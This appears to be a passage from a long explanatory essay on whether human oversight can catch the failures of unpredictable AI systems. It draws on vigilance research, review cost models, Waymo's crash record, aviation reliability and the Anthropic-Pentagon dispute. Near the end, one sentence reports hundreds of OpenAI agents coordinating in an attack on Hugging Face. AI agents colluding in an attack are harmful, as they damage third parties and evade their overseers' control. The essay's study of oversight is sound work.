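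Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis found no significant difference between experiments that provided explanations, a popular remedy, and experiments that did not. Showing the AI's confidence also made no significant difference. Gagan Bansal and colleagues reported in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. The experiments in the meta-analysis used many different kinds of explanations and confidence scores, so a good explanation or a well-calibrated score may still help, but designers can't assume that adding one will.

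Confidence scores may be more useful for deciding which cases a person sees. All but one of the 2012 road-sign reader's errors were among the roughly 840 photographs with the lowest confidence. If a person checked only those, about one photograph in 13 would contain an error, compared with one in 185 across the full set, so errors would be common enough to avoid the strongest prevalence effect.

Veronica Hernström and colleagues (2025) used this approach with a learning system in a Swedish breast cancer screening trial of about 106,000 women. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each one, and usually only those with the highest scores went to two radiologists, while one radiologist read the rest. Radiologists had 44% less reading to do, and screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the group screened without AI. The software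 also marked suspicious areas, so the trial doesn't show how much of the improvement came from referral alone. A radiologist still read every image and could catch a cancer that the software had confidently missed.

Without that protection, selective referral doesn't show the supervisor the errors the system makes confidently. It would work poorly for the most accurate agent on Princeton's GAIA test, because that agent's confidence barely distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones.

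Practice with planted errors is another way to counter rarity. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for the low-prevalence effect, including having two people search together and forcing people to answer more slowly. Only short bursts of searching with common targets and immediate feedback raised the detection of rare targets. The bursts also increased false alarms, so they probably made people more willing to report a target, not just better at seeing one. That may be worthwhile when missing a target does much more harm than checking a false alarm.

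Bainbridge warned against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because operators would stop trusting it. Airports avoid this problem by inserting images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real luggage and telling the screener straight afterwards that the weapon was not real. An employer could slip known errors into a queue of AI outputs in the same way. The Wharton experiments suggest this might help. When Shaw and Nave paid people for right answers and told them after each question whether they were right, people rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, up from 20.0%. They still followed more than half of the wrong answers, and the experiment does not separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback.

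Designers can also keep the person in practice. Airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand from time to time and train them in how the automation can fail. The F-16's ground-collision system reverses the roles, so the pilot flies while the automatic system watches for the rare emergency. This suits both, because the pilot stays active and a computer can keep monitoring without losing focus, but it only works for dangers that engineers can define in advance.

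Failures that nobody foresaw are the hardest to prepare for. Bainbridge noted that a simulator cannot reproduce an unknown fault, so operators have to practise general strategies for diagnosing faults. Even then, a vague target is harder to find than a specific one. *How did I miss that?* describes an experiment in which people looked for particular objects and also for anything in certain broad categories. When the category targets were rarer, people missed 37.5% of them, compared with 5% of the particular objects. Someone told to watch an AI system for "anything unusual" has an even vaguer target, and may see it only once in years of work.

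## How does the answer change the case for human oversight?

Many calls for a human in the loop start from the unpredictability of AI. The argument usually runs like this:

1. The system will sometimes fail in ways that nobody can foresee.
2. Some of those failures would cause serious harm.
3. We should prevent serious harm when we can.
4. Therefore a person should approve the system's actions or stand ready to stop them.

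The conclusion doesn't follow, because a person who approves everything would meet the requirement for oversight without preventing any failures. The argument also needs the premise that people catch enough of the machine's failures without overriding too many of its correct decisions. The experiments on supervisors suggest that this is often false. Even where it is true, a narrower operating domain or a simple backup controller might prevent the same harm with fewer resources.

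The dispute over whether unpredictability is fundamental concerns only the first premise. It doesn't settle whether people can recognise a failure when it happens, which may be easy even if nobody could have predicted it. No engineer can list in advance every 20 speed-limit sign that a network will read as a 70, but a driver who looks at the sign can see the mistake. A doctor often can't check a language model's diagnosis so easily, and people supervising a system much more intelligent than themselves might not be able to check its output at all. Yampolskiy's reasons for thinking unpredictability is permanent are therefore also reasons to doubt that human approval would help.

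*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes the irony that developers often build AI to improve on the judgement of human experts, who then become its overseers. It also cites cases in which operators caught a machine's errors.

The missing premise can be partly true. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes MIDAS, a system that Michigan used to detect fraud in unemployment claims. It accused people and began taking money from their wages without any human involvement. An audit later found that 93% of these accusations were wrong. When a human reviewer took part, 44% were still wrong. The two groups of cases may have differed, but if they were alike and the reviewers upheld every true accusation, the reviewers must have dismissed about 94% of the false ones.

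### When review does more good than harm

A reviewer does good by catching failures and does harm by overruling correct decisions, and the review itself costs time and money. Suppose a system makes N decisions and a share f of them are failures. The reviewer catches a share d of the failures and overrules a share o of the correct decisions. If a failure does harm H, a spoiled decision does harm h and each review costs c, then review pays when

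N·f·d·H > N·(1 − f)·o·h + N·c

This assumes that catching a failure prevents all of its harm. The table shows results for 10,000 decisions checked by a reviewer who catches 60% of failures and overrules 2% of correct decisions. It leaves out the cost of review and counts each spoiled decision as one unit of harm.

| | 1% failure rate | 0.1% failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Failures stopped | 60 | 6 |
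| Correct decisions spoiled | 198 | about 200 |
| Net benefit if a failure is as harmful as a spoiled decision | −138 | −194 |
| Net benefit if a failure is 10 times as harmful | +402 | −140 |
| Net benefit if a failure is 100 times as harmful | +5,802 | +400 |

If a missed failure and a spoiled decision are equally harmful, review makes things worse even at the 1% failure rate. There would be 100 bad outcomes without review and 238 with it (40 missed failures and 198 spoiled decisions). Review is justified only if a failure is at least 3.3 times as harmful as a spoiled decision at the 1% rate, or 33 times at the 0.1% rate. The real figure at the 0.1% rate is probably higher, because people miss a larger share of failures when failures are rare.

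A system's failure and a mistaken override often do very different amounts of harm. If software clears medical scans as healthy, a failure may be a missed cancer, while overruling a correct decision may only mean an unnecessary second scan. Suppose a missed cancer counts as 100 units of harm, an unnecessary scan as 1, and the effort of each review as 0.1, or 1,000 units in total. Review is then clearly worthwhile at the 1% rate but not at the 0.1% rate, where it adds 600 units more harm than it prevents. The override can also be the more harmful mistake. A fighter pilot who overrides the ground-collision system when it is right will probably die, while an unnecessary pull-up does little harm.

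Reviewers can catch more failures if they are willing to overrule more correct decisions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as a signal-detection task, in which a person looks for cues that something is wrong and has to tell them apart from ordinary variation. If the cues suggest a probability p that the output is wrong, overruling it does more good than harm when

p > h/(H + h)

In the scan example, the reviewer should order a second scan whenever the chance of a missed cancer is above about 1%.

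People may overrule a system more or less often than this rule calls for. The philosopher Alex John London writes in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that professionals routinely overestimate their own judgement compared with statistical methods, which would lead them to overrule too often. But an employer who rewards speed may discourage them from overruling at all. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends that overriding a system should not harm a person's career.

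The calculation looks better for oversight when people see only the doubtful cases. Suppose the 1,000 decisions with the lowest confidence scores contain 90 of the 100 failures. A reviewer with the same abilities would stop 54 failures and spoil only about 18 correct decisions, for a tenth of the cost. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes a rule for choosing which documents to refer to a person, which is to refer a document only if

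q < 1 − r − c/L

Here q is the probability that the software has read the document correctly, r is the chance of an error remaining after review, c is the cost of review, and L is the loss from an error. If r is 2% and an error costs 100 times as much as a review, a person should review every document for which q is below 97%.

How much review a system needs can therefore depend more on how well it ranks its own errors than on its accuracy. *READY or Not* (2026) proposes judging business agents together with their reviewers, and either measuring how often the reviewers succeed or stating the assumed success rate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, under this method, two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points needed people to review 39.2% and 29.6% of their work to reach the same reliability.

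### When nobody knows the failure rate

These calculations require an estimate of the failure rate, f, which may be wrong when conditions change. In the scan example, with failures 100 times as harmful as spoiled decisions, review prevents more harm than it causes when the failure rate is above 0.2%. A hospital that measured a rate of 0.1% would be right to drop review. If a new scanner then raised the rate to 0.5%, there would be 50 failures in 10,000 scans. Reviewers would have stopped 30 of them, preventing 3,000 units of harm while causing about 1,200. The hospital might not notice the change, because it would no longer be checking. The reviewers' figures, d and o, could also be different for images from the new scanner.

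In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) estimates how much time is lost by being wrong about the failure rate. In his main example, a person checks drafts written by AI. Finding an error takes five minutes on average and repairing it takes ten, but an error that gets through causes 600 minutes of work later. Checking saves time if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. If the true figure is 9%, someone who believes it is ten times lower checks too little and loses an average of 33.5 minutes per draft, including the later work. Someone who believes it is ten times higher checks too much but loses only about seven minutes.

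He also ran a small experiment in which an AI model checked drafts that each contained nine figures. When he told it the drafting model made errors a tenth as often as it really did, it checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of drafts. When he gave it the correct error rate, it let none through. The experiment involved no people, so it supports the logic of his model more than any claim about human reviewers.

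When errors do serious harm and the failure rate is uncertain, checking too much is usually better than checking too little. But if the harm has no known upper limit, we can't calculate the expected harm reliably. Suppose one decision in a million does 100 million units of harm. Over 10,000 decisions, the expected harm is a million units, and a reviewer who catches 60% of failures would reduce that to 400,000. If the true rate is one in ten million, both figures are ten times smaller, but we could almost never tell from 10,000 trials which rate is right.

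### Four cases

For human oversight, whether people can limit the harm a learning system causes matters at least as much as whether its unpredictability is permanent. Harm is bounded by design if engineers have restricted what the system can do so that its failures cannot exceed a known level of damage.

| Case | What it supports | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictability is permanent and harm is unbounded | No deployment, or permanent approval if people demonstrably catch almost every dangerous failure | One missed failure could outweigh all the benefits |
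| Unpredictability is permanent but harm is bounded by design | A restricted operating domain, with review where it pays | The limits hold whatever the system does |
| Unpredictability is temporary | Oversight that ends when the evidence suffices | As failures become rarer, review eventually costs more than it saves |
| Nobody knows whether it is permanent | Human approval in a restricted domain at first, and no deployment if harm could be unbounded | Removing oversight too early is usually the more expensive mistake |

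Even if unpredictability is fundamental, permanent human approval of each output suits only a fairly narrow set of systems. Their failures have to be serious, their outputs have to be much easier to check than to predict, and their decisions have to arrive slowly enough for careful review. A system that makes large bank transfers might qualify, because a clerk can compare each transfer with its invoice. If the outputs are hard to check, a permanent reviewer gives little protection.

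Permanent unpredictability is less alarming when a system can do little harm. KataGo may always have undiscovered weaknesses, but the worst they can cause is a lost game of Go, so nobody needs to approve its moves. Run-time assurance systems in aircraft apply the same idea by limiting what an unpredictable controller can do.

If unpredictability is temporary, developers can reduce oversight in stages. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* proposes starting in "shadow mode", in which the software's results are not used. In the next stage, people check the results before anyone uses them. Later the software handles some low-risk fields by itself, and finally it works alone within a stated scope. The scheme has not yet been tried in practice. It requires the developer to requalify the system after any change to the model, the prompt or image preparation,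 so oversight may have to return after it has ended. Almost all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described a human in the loop as the current default, and many expected a similar progression, to a human on the loop.

Most uses of language models probably belong in the fourth row, since researchers have neither proved that the models' failures are permanent nor shown how to remove them. Waiting for a settled answer can also do harm. In the Swedish screening trial, the group screened with AI had 1.4 more cancers detected per 1,000 women, so a health service that waits may miss cancers.

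### People are unpredictable too

Nobody can read a judge's or a doctor's neurons, and people often make surprising mistakes, so it may seem unfair to demand more of machines. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) cites John Zerilli and colleagues, who dispute both that medical AI must be more transparent than human decision-makers and that anyone can effectively inspect human decisions.

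This is a good objection to requiring transparency only from machines, but it doesn't show that machines can go unsupervised, because people are supervised too. Banks, for example, often have one employee enter a payment and another approve it.

Copies of a model are also more likely than people to make the same mistake at once. Suppose 1,000 drivers each have an independent 1% chance of misreading a certain sign. About ten will misread it, and almost certainly no more than 30. If 1,000 cars run the same network and see the sign in the same conditions, either all of them misread it or none do. The average number of errors over many signs may be the same, but simultaneous errors are harder to handle. A hospital, for example, can cope with ten wrong doses in a day far more easily than with a thousand.

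People share errors as well. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes the whole breast and nearby tissue, because they believed that removing more tissue made cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed otherwise. When copies of a program share an error, developers can correct all of them at once. The best response to shared errors is an independent check, which could come from a different model or a measuring instrument. A person is also useful as a check because human mistakes tend to differ from the machine's, but not if the person simply follows the machine.

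People can also be held accountable for their decisions. Crootof and colleagues note that society has developed ways to question decision-makers and find errors in their reasoning, whereas algorithms' failures can be hard to assess afterwards. A doctor who makes a serious mistake may have to explain it, pay damages or stop practising, which gives doctors a reason to be careful. An investigator can compare a doctor's explanation with the evidence and with what other doctors would have done, even though the explanation may be a rationalisation.

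Accountability does not require a person to approve every output. Durán and Jongsma point out that doctors are responsible for how they use MRI scanners, although most could not fully explain how the machines work.

### Medicines that nobody understands

Doctors have long used treatments without knowing why they work. London cites aspirin, which doctors prescribed for pain for almost a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and lithium, which has stabilised patients' moods for decades although nobody is sure how. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors, as they did with radical mastectomy. He concludes that careful testing matters more than explanation when knowledge of causes is incomplete, and that rejecting a more accurate model because it is opaque can lead to deaths.

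London also interprets the pneumonia and asthma case differently from the researchers who withheld their neural network. He thinks the network's prediction about asthma was correct, and that the danger was in using that prediction to decide which patients would be safe without intensive care. He therefore argues that regulators should approve a system only for the specific decisions for which tests have shown it to be accurate.

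Durán and Jongsma provide a philosophical basis for this approach, called computational reliabilism. It holds that people are justified in believing a system's results if a reliable process produced them, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They list four kinds of evidence for reliability:

- comparison with known solutions and experimental data
- tests of whether the results depend on arbitrary details of the model
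- the record of past successes and failures
- expert judgement

They doubt that a second, readable model can establish trust in the first, because someone would then have to show that the second model's explanation was reliable. Rudin's case for readable models starts from a similar doubt.

The comparison with drugs supports using opaque systems only under fairly strict conditions. A drug's chemical composition stays the same, but developers may update a model every few months. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) argues that such updates, together with changes in the patients and data, are a problem for computational reliabilism. A system's good record may come from an earlier version or a different group of patients. The paper concludes that reliabilism does not yet settle what doctors should do when they disagree with the system.

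A more accurate model does not necessarily benefit patients more. If doctors can tell when a readable model is wrong, they may get better results with it than with a slightly more accurate opaque one. Only a trial that measures patient outcomes can show which is better.

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) proposes a middle course in which people accept a system's answers by default where it has proved reliable, but someone can overrule it for a specific reason, such as contradictory evidence. This is closer to having a human on the loop than to having one who must approve everything.

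Durán and Jongsma themselves want to keep people in the loop, because being justified in believing a result is not enough to justify acting on it. They describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of a dangerous infection in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once. Others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Both groups could accept the algorithm's estimate and say they were putting safety first. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear, starting with this gap between belief and action.

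### Reasons that don't depend on unpredictability

How to weigh the side effects against the risk of infection depends on what the parents and doctors value, so the case for involving them would remain even if engineers eliminated unpredictability.

Crootof and colleagues identify nine roles for a human in the loop, and several have little to do with accuracy. A person may be there to give reasons for a decision, to respect the dignity of those it affects, to take responsibility, or just to slow the process down. They cite a 2021 study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved, although the way the data was gathered had a much larger effect.

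In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, the legal scholars Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) offer a reason for human judgement that is specific to courts. They think those who judge should be open to judgement themselves, as jurors are, because any juror could one day be a defendant. By this standard, courts will be ready for robot judges only when robots can also be defendants. In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue that this exchange of roles makes mercy possible and that nobody can automate mercy, even in principle. They intend the argument to hold even if machines produce better results in every measurable way.

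One could reply to this argument that exchangeable roles matter because they encourage fairness and restraint, and that a society might secure these in other ways, such as public control over how an AI judge works. Whether anything would still be missing is a moral question that research on neural networks can't answer.

These reasons for oversight hold only if the person has real power over the decision. *Humanwashing* (2026) warns that a vague assurance of a human in the loop can help an organisation avoid accountability. Someone who signs whatever the system produces can't explain the decision or show mercy.

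Oversight for the sake of legitimacy can also reduce accuracy. If human judges get 3% of 10,000 rulings wrong and a machine would get 1% wrong, keeping the judges means 200 more wrong rulings. A society might reasonably accept the extra errors in criminal trials but not in reading medical scans, where few patients would choose a human reader who missed more cancers.

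## How much evidence justifies removing the human driver?

Driverless taxis are the clearest case of a learning system that no longer has a human supervisor on board. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the best-established service in the United States. Because nobody is behind the wheel to correct a mistake, the company needs evidence that serious mistakes are rare, and it can calculate how much evidence with simple statistics.

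### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If some value of p would make a clean record less than 5% likely, we can rule that value out with 95% confidence. The largest value we can't rule out satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

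p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1%. Lowering that limit to one in a million takes 3 million trials without a failure.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the American research institute RAND calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. American traffic crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do not exceed that rate, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

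The 275 million miles is a minimum that assumes no deaths, and one death would raise it to about 435 million. Even a fleet with half the human death rate would have a 78% chance of at least one death in 275 million miles, and so of failing the test. Showing that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so studying them takes far fewer miles. Kalra and Paddock put the minimum at 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes.

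By 2020, when Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix, it had driven about 20 million miles on public roads, mostly with a person at the wheel. Even if none of those miles had involved a death, the upper limit on its death rate would have been 15 per 100 million miles, almost 14 times the human rate. So Waymo could not have shown from road testing alone that its cars were less deadly than human drivers before it removed the driver.

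Kalra told Congress in *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits* (2017) that there was no proven, practical way to establish the safety of autonomous vehicles before their widespread use. She compared them to teenage drivers, who need experience to become safe but endanger others while they get it. She advised starting with small pilot projects in restricted conditions and allowing more cars once the first ones had proved safe.

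### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation sets a much stricter standard. The Federal Aviation Administration's *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024) defines an "extremely improbable" failure as one not expected to happen during the operational life of all aircraft of a given type. Engineers usually translate this into less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

The International Federation of Airworthiness explains how regulators arrived at such a small number. Faults in aircraft systems accounted for about four accidents per 10 million flight hours, and the regulators wanted fewer than one. They assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 faults that could each cause a fatal accident, so each could cause at most a hundredth of the permitted accidents.

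By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this for a single type of fault would take 3 billion hours without a failure, which is equivalent to 10,000 aircraft flying non-stop for 34 years. Road traffic requires less evidence, since human driving results in about 270 deaths per billion hours at 25 miles per hour.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Ricky Butler and George Finelli considered whether anything could shorten such tests. One idea is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In an experiment they cite, a program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of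 testing.

Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and take a majority vote of their outputs. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. Engineers can't establish independence by testing, because if shared errors occur once in 10 million hours, a team could test for 100 years and probably never see one. Multiplying a machine's failure rate by its supervisor's miss rate is unreliable because it also assumes independence, and the cases the machine gets wrong may be harder for the person to catch.

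Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either accept a lower standard or give up on demonstrating reliability by experiment. Butler preferred the second course, arguing on a NASA page under his name that mathematical methods are the only option left for life-critical systems. Car makers can't yet rely on these methods for a neural network that interprets the road, since no tool in the 2026 verification competition proved any road-sign case safe.

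This argument applies to all software, including programs whose engineers wrote and understand every line. So testing can't demonstrate extreme reliability, whether or not the unpredictability of learning systems is fundamental.

### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company publishes its crash rates alongside an estimate for human drivers in the same places:

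| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% rarer, and those that injured cyclists were 86% rarer. The figures include every crash in which something touched a moving Waymo car, regardless of who was at fault. The smallest reduction in injury crashes, 48%, was in front-to-rear collisions, perhaps because Waymo's software can do little to stop another driver from hitting its car from behind.

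The Waymo figures come from federally required crash reports, and the human figures come from police records for the same counties, excluding freeways. The company gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, which matters because human injury-crash rates range from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The company also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%.

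Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in 67.1 million miles in Los Angeles. By the 3/n rule, the upper limit on its rate of such crashes there is 0.045 per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.15. It had none in Atlanta either, but it drove only 8.6 million miles there, so the upper limit is 0.35, above the human rate of 0.22. The Atlanta record alone is therefore very weak evidence that Waymo is safer than human drivers there.

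Waymo's record can't yet show whether its cars are involved in fewer deaths than human drivers. At the national rate, human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over the same distance, so even a record with no deaths would barely have been distinguishable from theirs. Waymo says it has too few miles for a separate comparison of fatal crashes. Federal reports for the year to May 2026 include one death, according to *Data*, a 2026 article on a Tucson news site. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell and was hit by another vehicle. The large fall in serious injuries suggests that deaths have fallen too, but only if serious crashes are about as likely to kill someone when a machine is driving as when a person is.

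### Independent checks and criticism

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, did its own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Skye Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The institute counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. It reviewed 736 reports from all driverless operators and judged that 22% met that standard, so the result depends partly on its judgement.

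The reduction varied a lot between cities. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* gives 76% for Phoenix, 71% for Los Angeles and 35% for San Francisco. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, but the two figures for that city cover different periods and kinds of crash, so both may be right. In Austin the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, though Waymo had driven few miles there.

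*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Injury claims for Waymo's cars were 92% less frequent than for drivers in general and 90% less frequent than for people in recent cars with modern safety features. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares only the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage figures from the companies but can't show how often driverless cars crash. Its results are consistent with Waymo's finding that crashes at intersections fell the most.

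Critics object that the average driver is too easy a benchmark, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Kalra put those factors at 29%, 2.5% and 10% of fatal crashes. If the shares are similar for serious injuries, removing all such crashes from the human record lowers the rate from 0.21 to about 0.12 per million miles, which is still roughly 11 times Waymo's.

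The type of street may matter more. Jacobs notes that half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was below 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human crashes. Slow crashes injure fewer people, so part of the fall in injuries could be due to the streets the cars drive on.

Waymo also combines miles from all its software versions. The 3/n rule assumes that the system stays the same, so strictly speaking every update restarts the count. The company reasonably replies that splitting the data would leave too little for a meaningful comparison, and it relies on a separate review to approve each new version. But nobody can show from road data alone that the current version is as safe as the average of its predecessors.

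### Failures that crash rates don't show

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Many Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service until the next day.

The engineers had foreseen dark traffic lights. The cars were supposed to treat them as four-way stops, and Waymo said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But a car sometimes sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many requests arrived at once that the answers came too slowly.

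For example, if 1,000 cars each need one minute of help per hour, at random times, about 17 workers are busy on average. If a power cut makes every car need that help once every five minutes, the company needs 200 workers. The company would not discover this problem from years of ordinary driving, because the cars would rarely all need help at once. Waymo later gave its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions with less hesitation, and revised its emergency procedures.

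The school-bus failures involved a familiar situation. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. The federal road safety regulator opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car drove around a stopped bus in Atlanta, and by early December the school district in Austin had reported about 20 similar cases. Waymo's recall of the software on about 3,000 cars consisted of an update it had already sent to them. Cars in Austin continued to pass stopped buses after the update, and a second federal agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, began its own investigation in January 2026.

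These cases appear in the crash statistics only if somebody was hit. Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, so a fair comparison requires the number of stopped buses each group encountered.

An earlier case shows how copies of one program can share a mistake. In December 2023, the software in a Waymo car in Phoenix wrongly predicted the path of a pickup truck being towed backwards at an odd angle, and the car hit the truck. A few minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same truck. The company changed the software and recalled the old version.

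Waymo has sometimes responded to a weakness by limiting where its cars drive. In May 2026 it stopped using freeways in Phoenix and other cities until it could improve how the cars handle construction zones. *Data* reports that federal records showed no Waymo incidents at freeway construction sites in Phoenix, so in that city, at least, the company acted before the problem appeared in crash reports.

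### The people who remain

Waymo has removed the driver but still employs people to help its cars. In a confusing situation, such as an unclear lane closure, a car can request help from a remote assistant, who sees its camera images and may suggest a route. The car's software stays in control and can reject the suggestion. In February 2026, the company told a US senator that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of roughly 3,000 cars. Waymo says this help is one reason it has been able to expand safely.

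Unlike a human on the loop, the assistants do not watch each car and wait for it to make a mistake. This avoids the boredom that makes supervisors miss rare failures, and it doesn't rely on the kind of split-second rescue that drivers on the Volvo test track often failed to make. But a car won't request help when it makes a mistake with high confidence.

Other people make detailed maps of lanes, kerbs, signs and traffic lights before the journey begins, so the car can compare what its sensors detect with what should be there. They also decide which streets, cities and weather the cars may drive in. The five areas in Waymo's published record get very little snow, for example, so that record is no evidence about driving on snowy roads.

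Waymo has made serious crashes rarer, which supports the view that engineers can greatly reduce the failures of learning systems. It has not made the remaining failures predictable. Engineers learned about the towed truck and the overloaded assistants from events on the road, and there are probably other weaknesses they don't yet know about. The case for removing the driver rests on measurements of how often harm occurs in a restricted domain, where one car's mistake can usually hurt only a few people.

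### Why AI agents are harder to measure

An AI agent that can browse the web, write programs and use a company's accounts has no comparable domain. Miles of city driving are fairly similar to one another, but an agent's tasks range from booking a flight to changing a bank's software, and users keep inventing new ones. A thousand successful bookings therefore provide almost no evidence that the agent would succeed at changing the bank's software.

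Crashes are also easy to notice, and the law requires companies to report them, whereas an agent's mistake may stay hidden in a spreadsheet for months. Police records provide a benchmark for how often human drivers crash, but there is no ready benchmark for how often office workers make mistakes like an agent's.

Even where people can count an agent's failures, they may need to observe an enormous number of tasks to show that disasters are rare enough. A million tasks without a disaster would put the upper limit on the disaster rate at three per million. If people gave such agents 100 million tasks a day, that limit would allow 300 disasters a day. The calculation also assumes that the tasks are independent, but the hundreds of OpenAI agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 were coordinating.

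Developers can apply Waymo's method to narrower jobs. If an agent only processes refunds below a fixed amount, the company can count its decisions, knows the maximum loss per mistake, and can compare the agent with past human decisions. The company could use that agent's record to decide when to stop requiring human approval.

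## How do weapons policy and AI law treat unpredictability?

Waymo built its record gradually, on streets it had chosen, and other drivers were not trying to make its cars crash. Armies can't test autonomous weapons this way. An enemy will look for conditions in which a weapon fails, and a war may end before anyone has seen enough attacks to estimate an error rate. Governments still have to decide how much unpredictability to accept. In 2026 a disagreement about this between Anthropic and the US defence department went to court.

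### Anthropic's two objections

Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the US government's classified networks. Its terms ruled out using its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no person involved. The defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted permission for "all lawful use". The dispute became public in January 2026, and on 26 February Anthropic's chief executive explained why the company would not agree (Amodei (2026), *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*).

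Amodei wrote that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons. He did not rule out such weapons permanently, and thought they might prove critical to national defence. Anthropic had offered to work with the department on research to make the systems more reliable, but the department had not accepted. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*, cites a source close to the company who gave a more specific reason, which is an example of the out-of-distribution problem. The source said that AI systems behave unpredictably in novel scenarios, which in a war could lead to friendly fire or unintended escalation.

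The next day, in an interview published as CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei said that AI models have a "basic unpredictability" that their makers have not solved in a technical sense. He seems to regard it as an engineering problem, since he offered joint research, which would make little sense if no research could help. But he did not claim to know how to solve it.

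His other objection was about oversight. He imagined an army of 10 million drones controlled by one person or a small group, and asked who would be able to say no. Having a person approve each attack would hardly be practical on that scale. If each approval took one minute, approving one attack per drone would take about 21,000 people a full eight-hour shift.

Anthropic's exclusion doesn't cover attacks that a person approves on the basis of Claude's output. In June, Amodei told Bloomberg that Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which according to Amnesty International killed 156 people, but that such a use would not have crossed the company's red lines. People often accept wrong advice from a machine, so a rule that only requires a person to make the final decision leaves much of the reliability problem unsolved.

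### The department's case

The department said it had no interest in using AI for either purpose. According to CBS News, it argued that federal law already prevents mass surveillance of Americans and that its own policies restrict fully autonomous weapons, so the contract did not need to mention them. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said people have to trust the military at some level to do the right thing.

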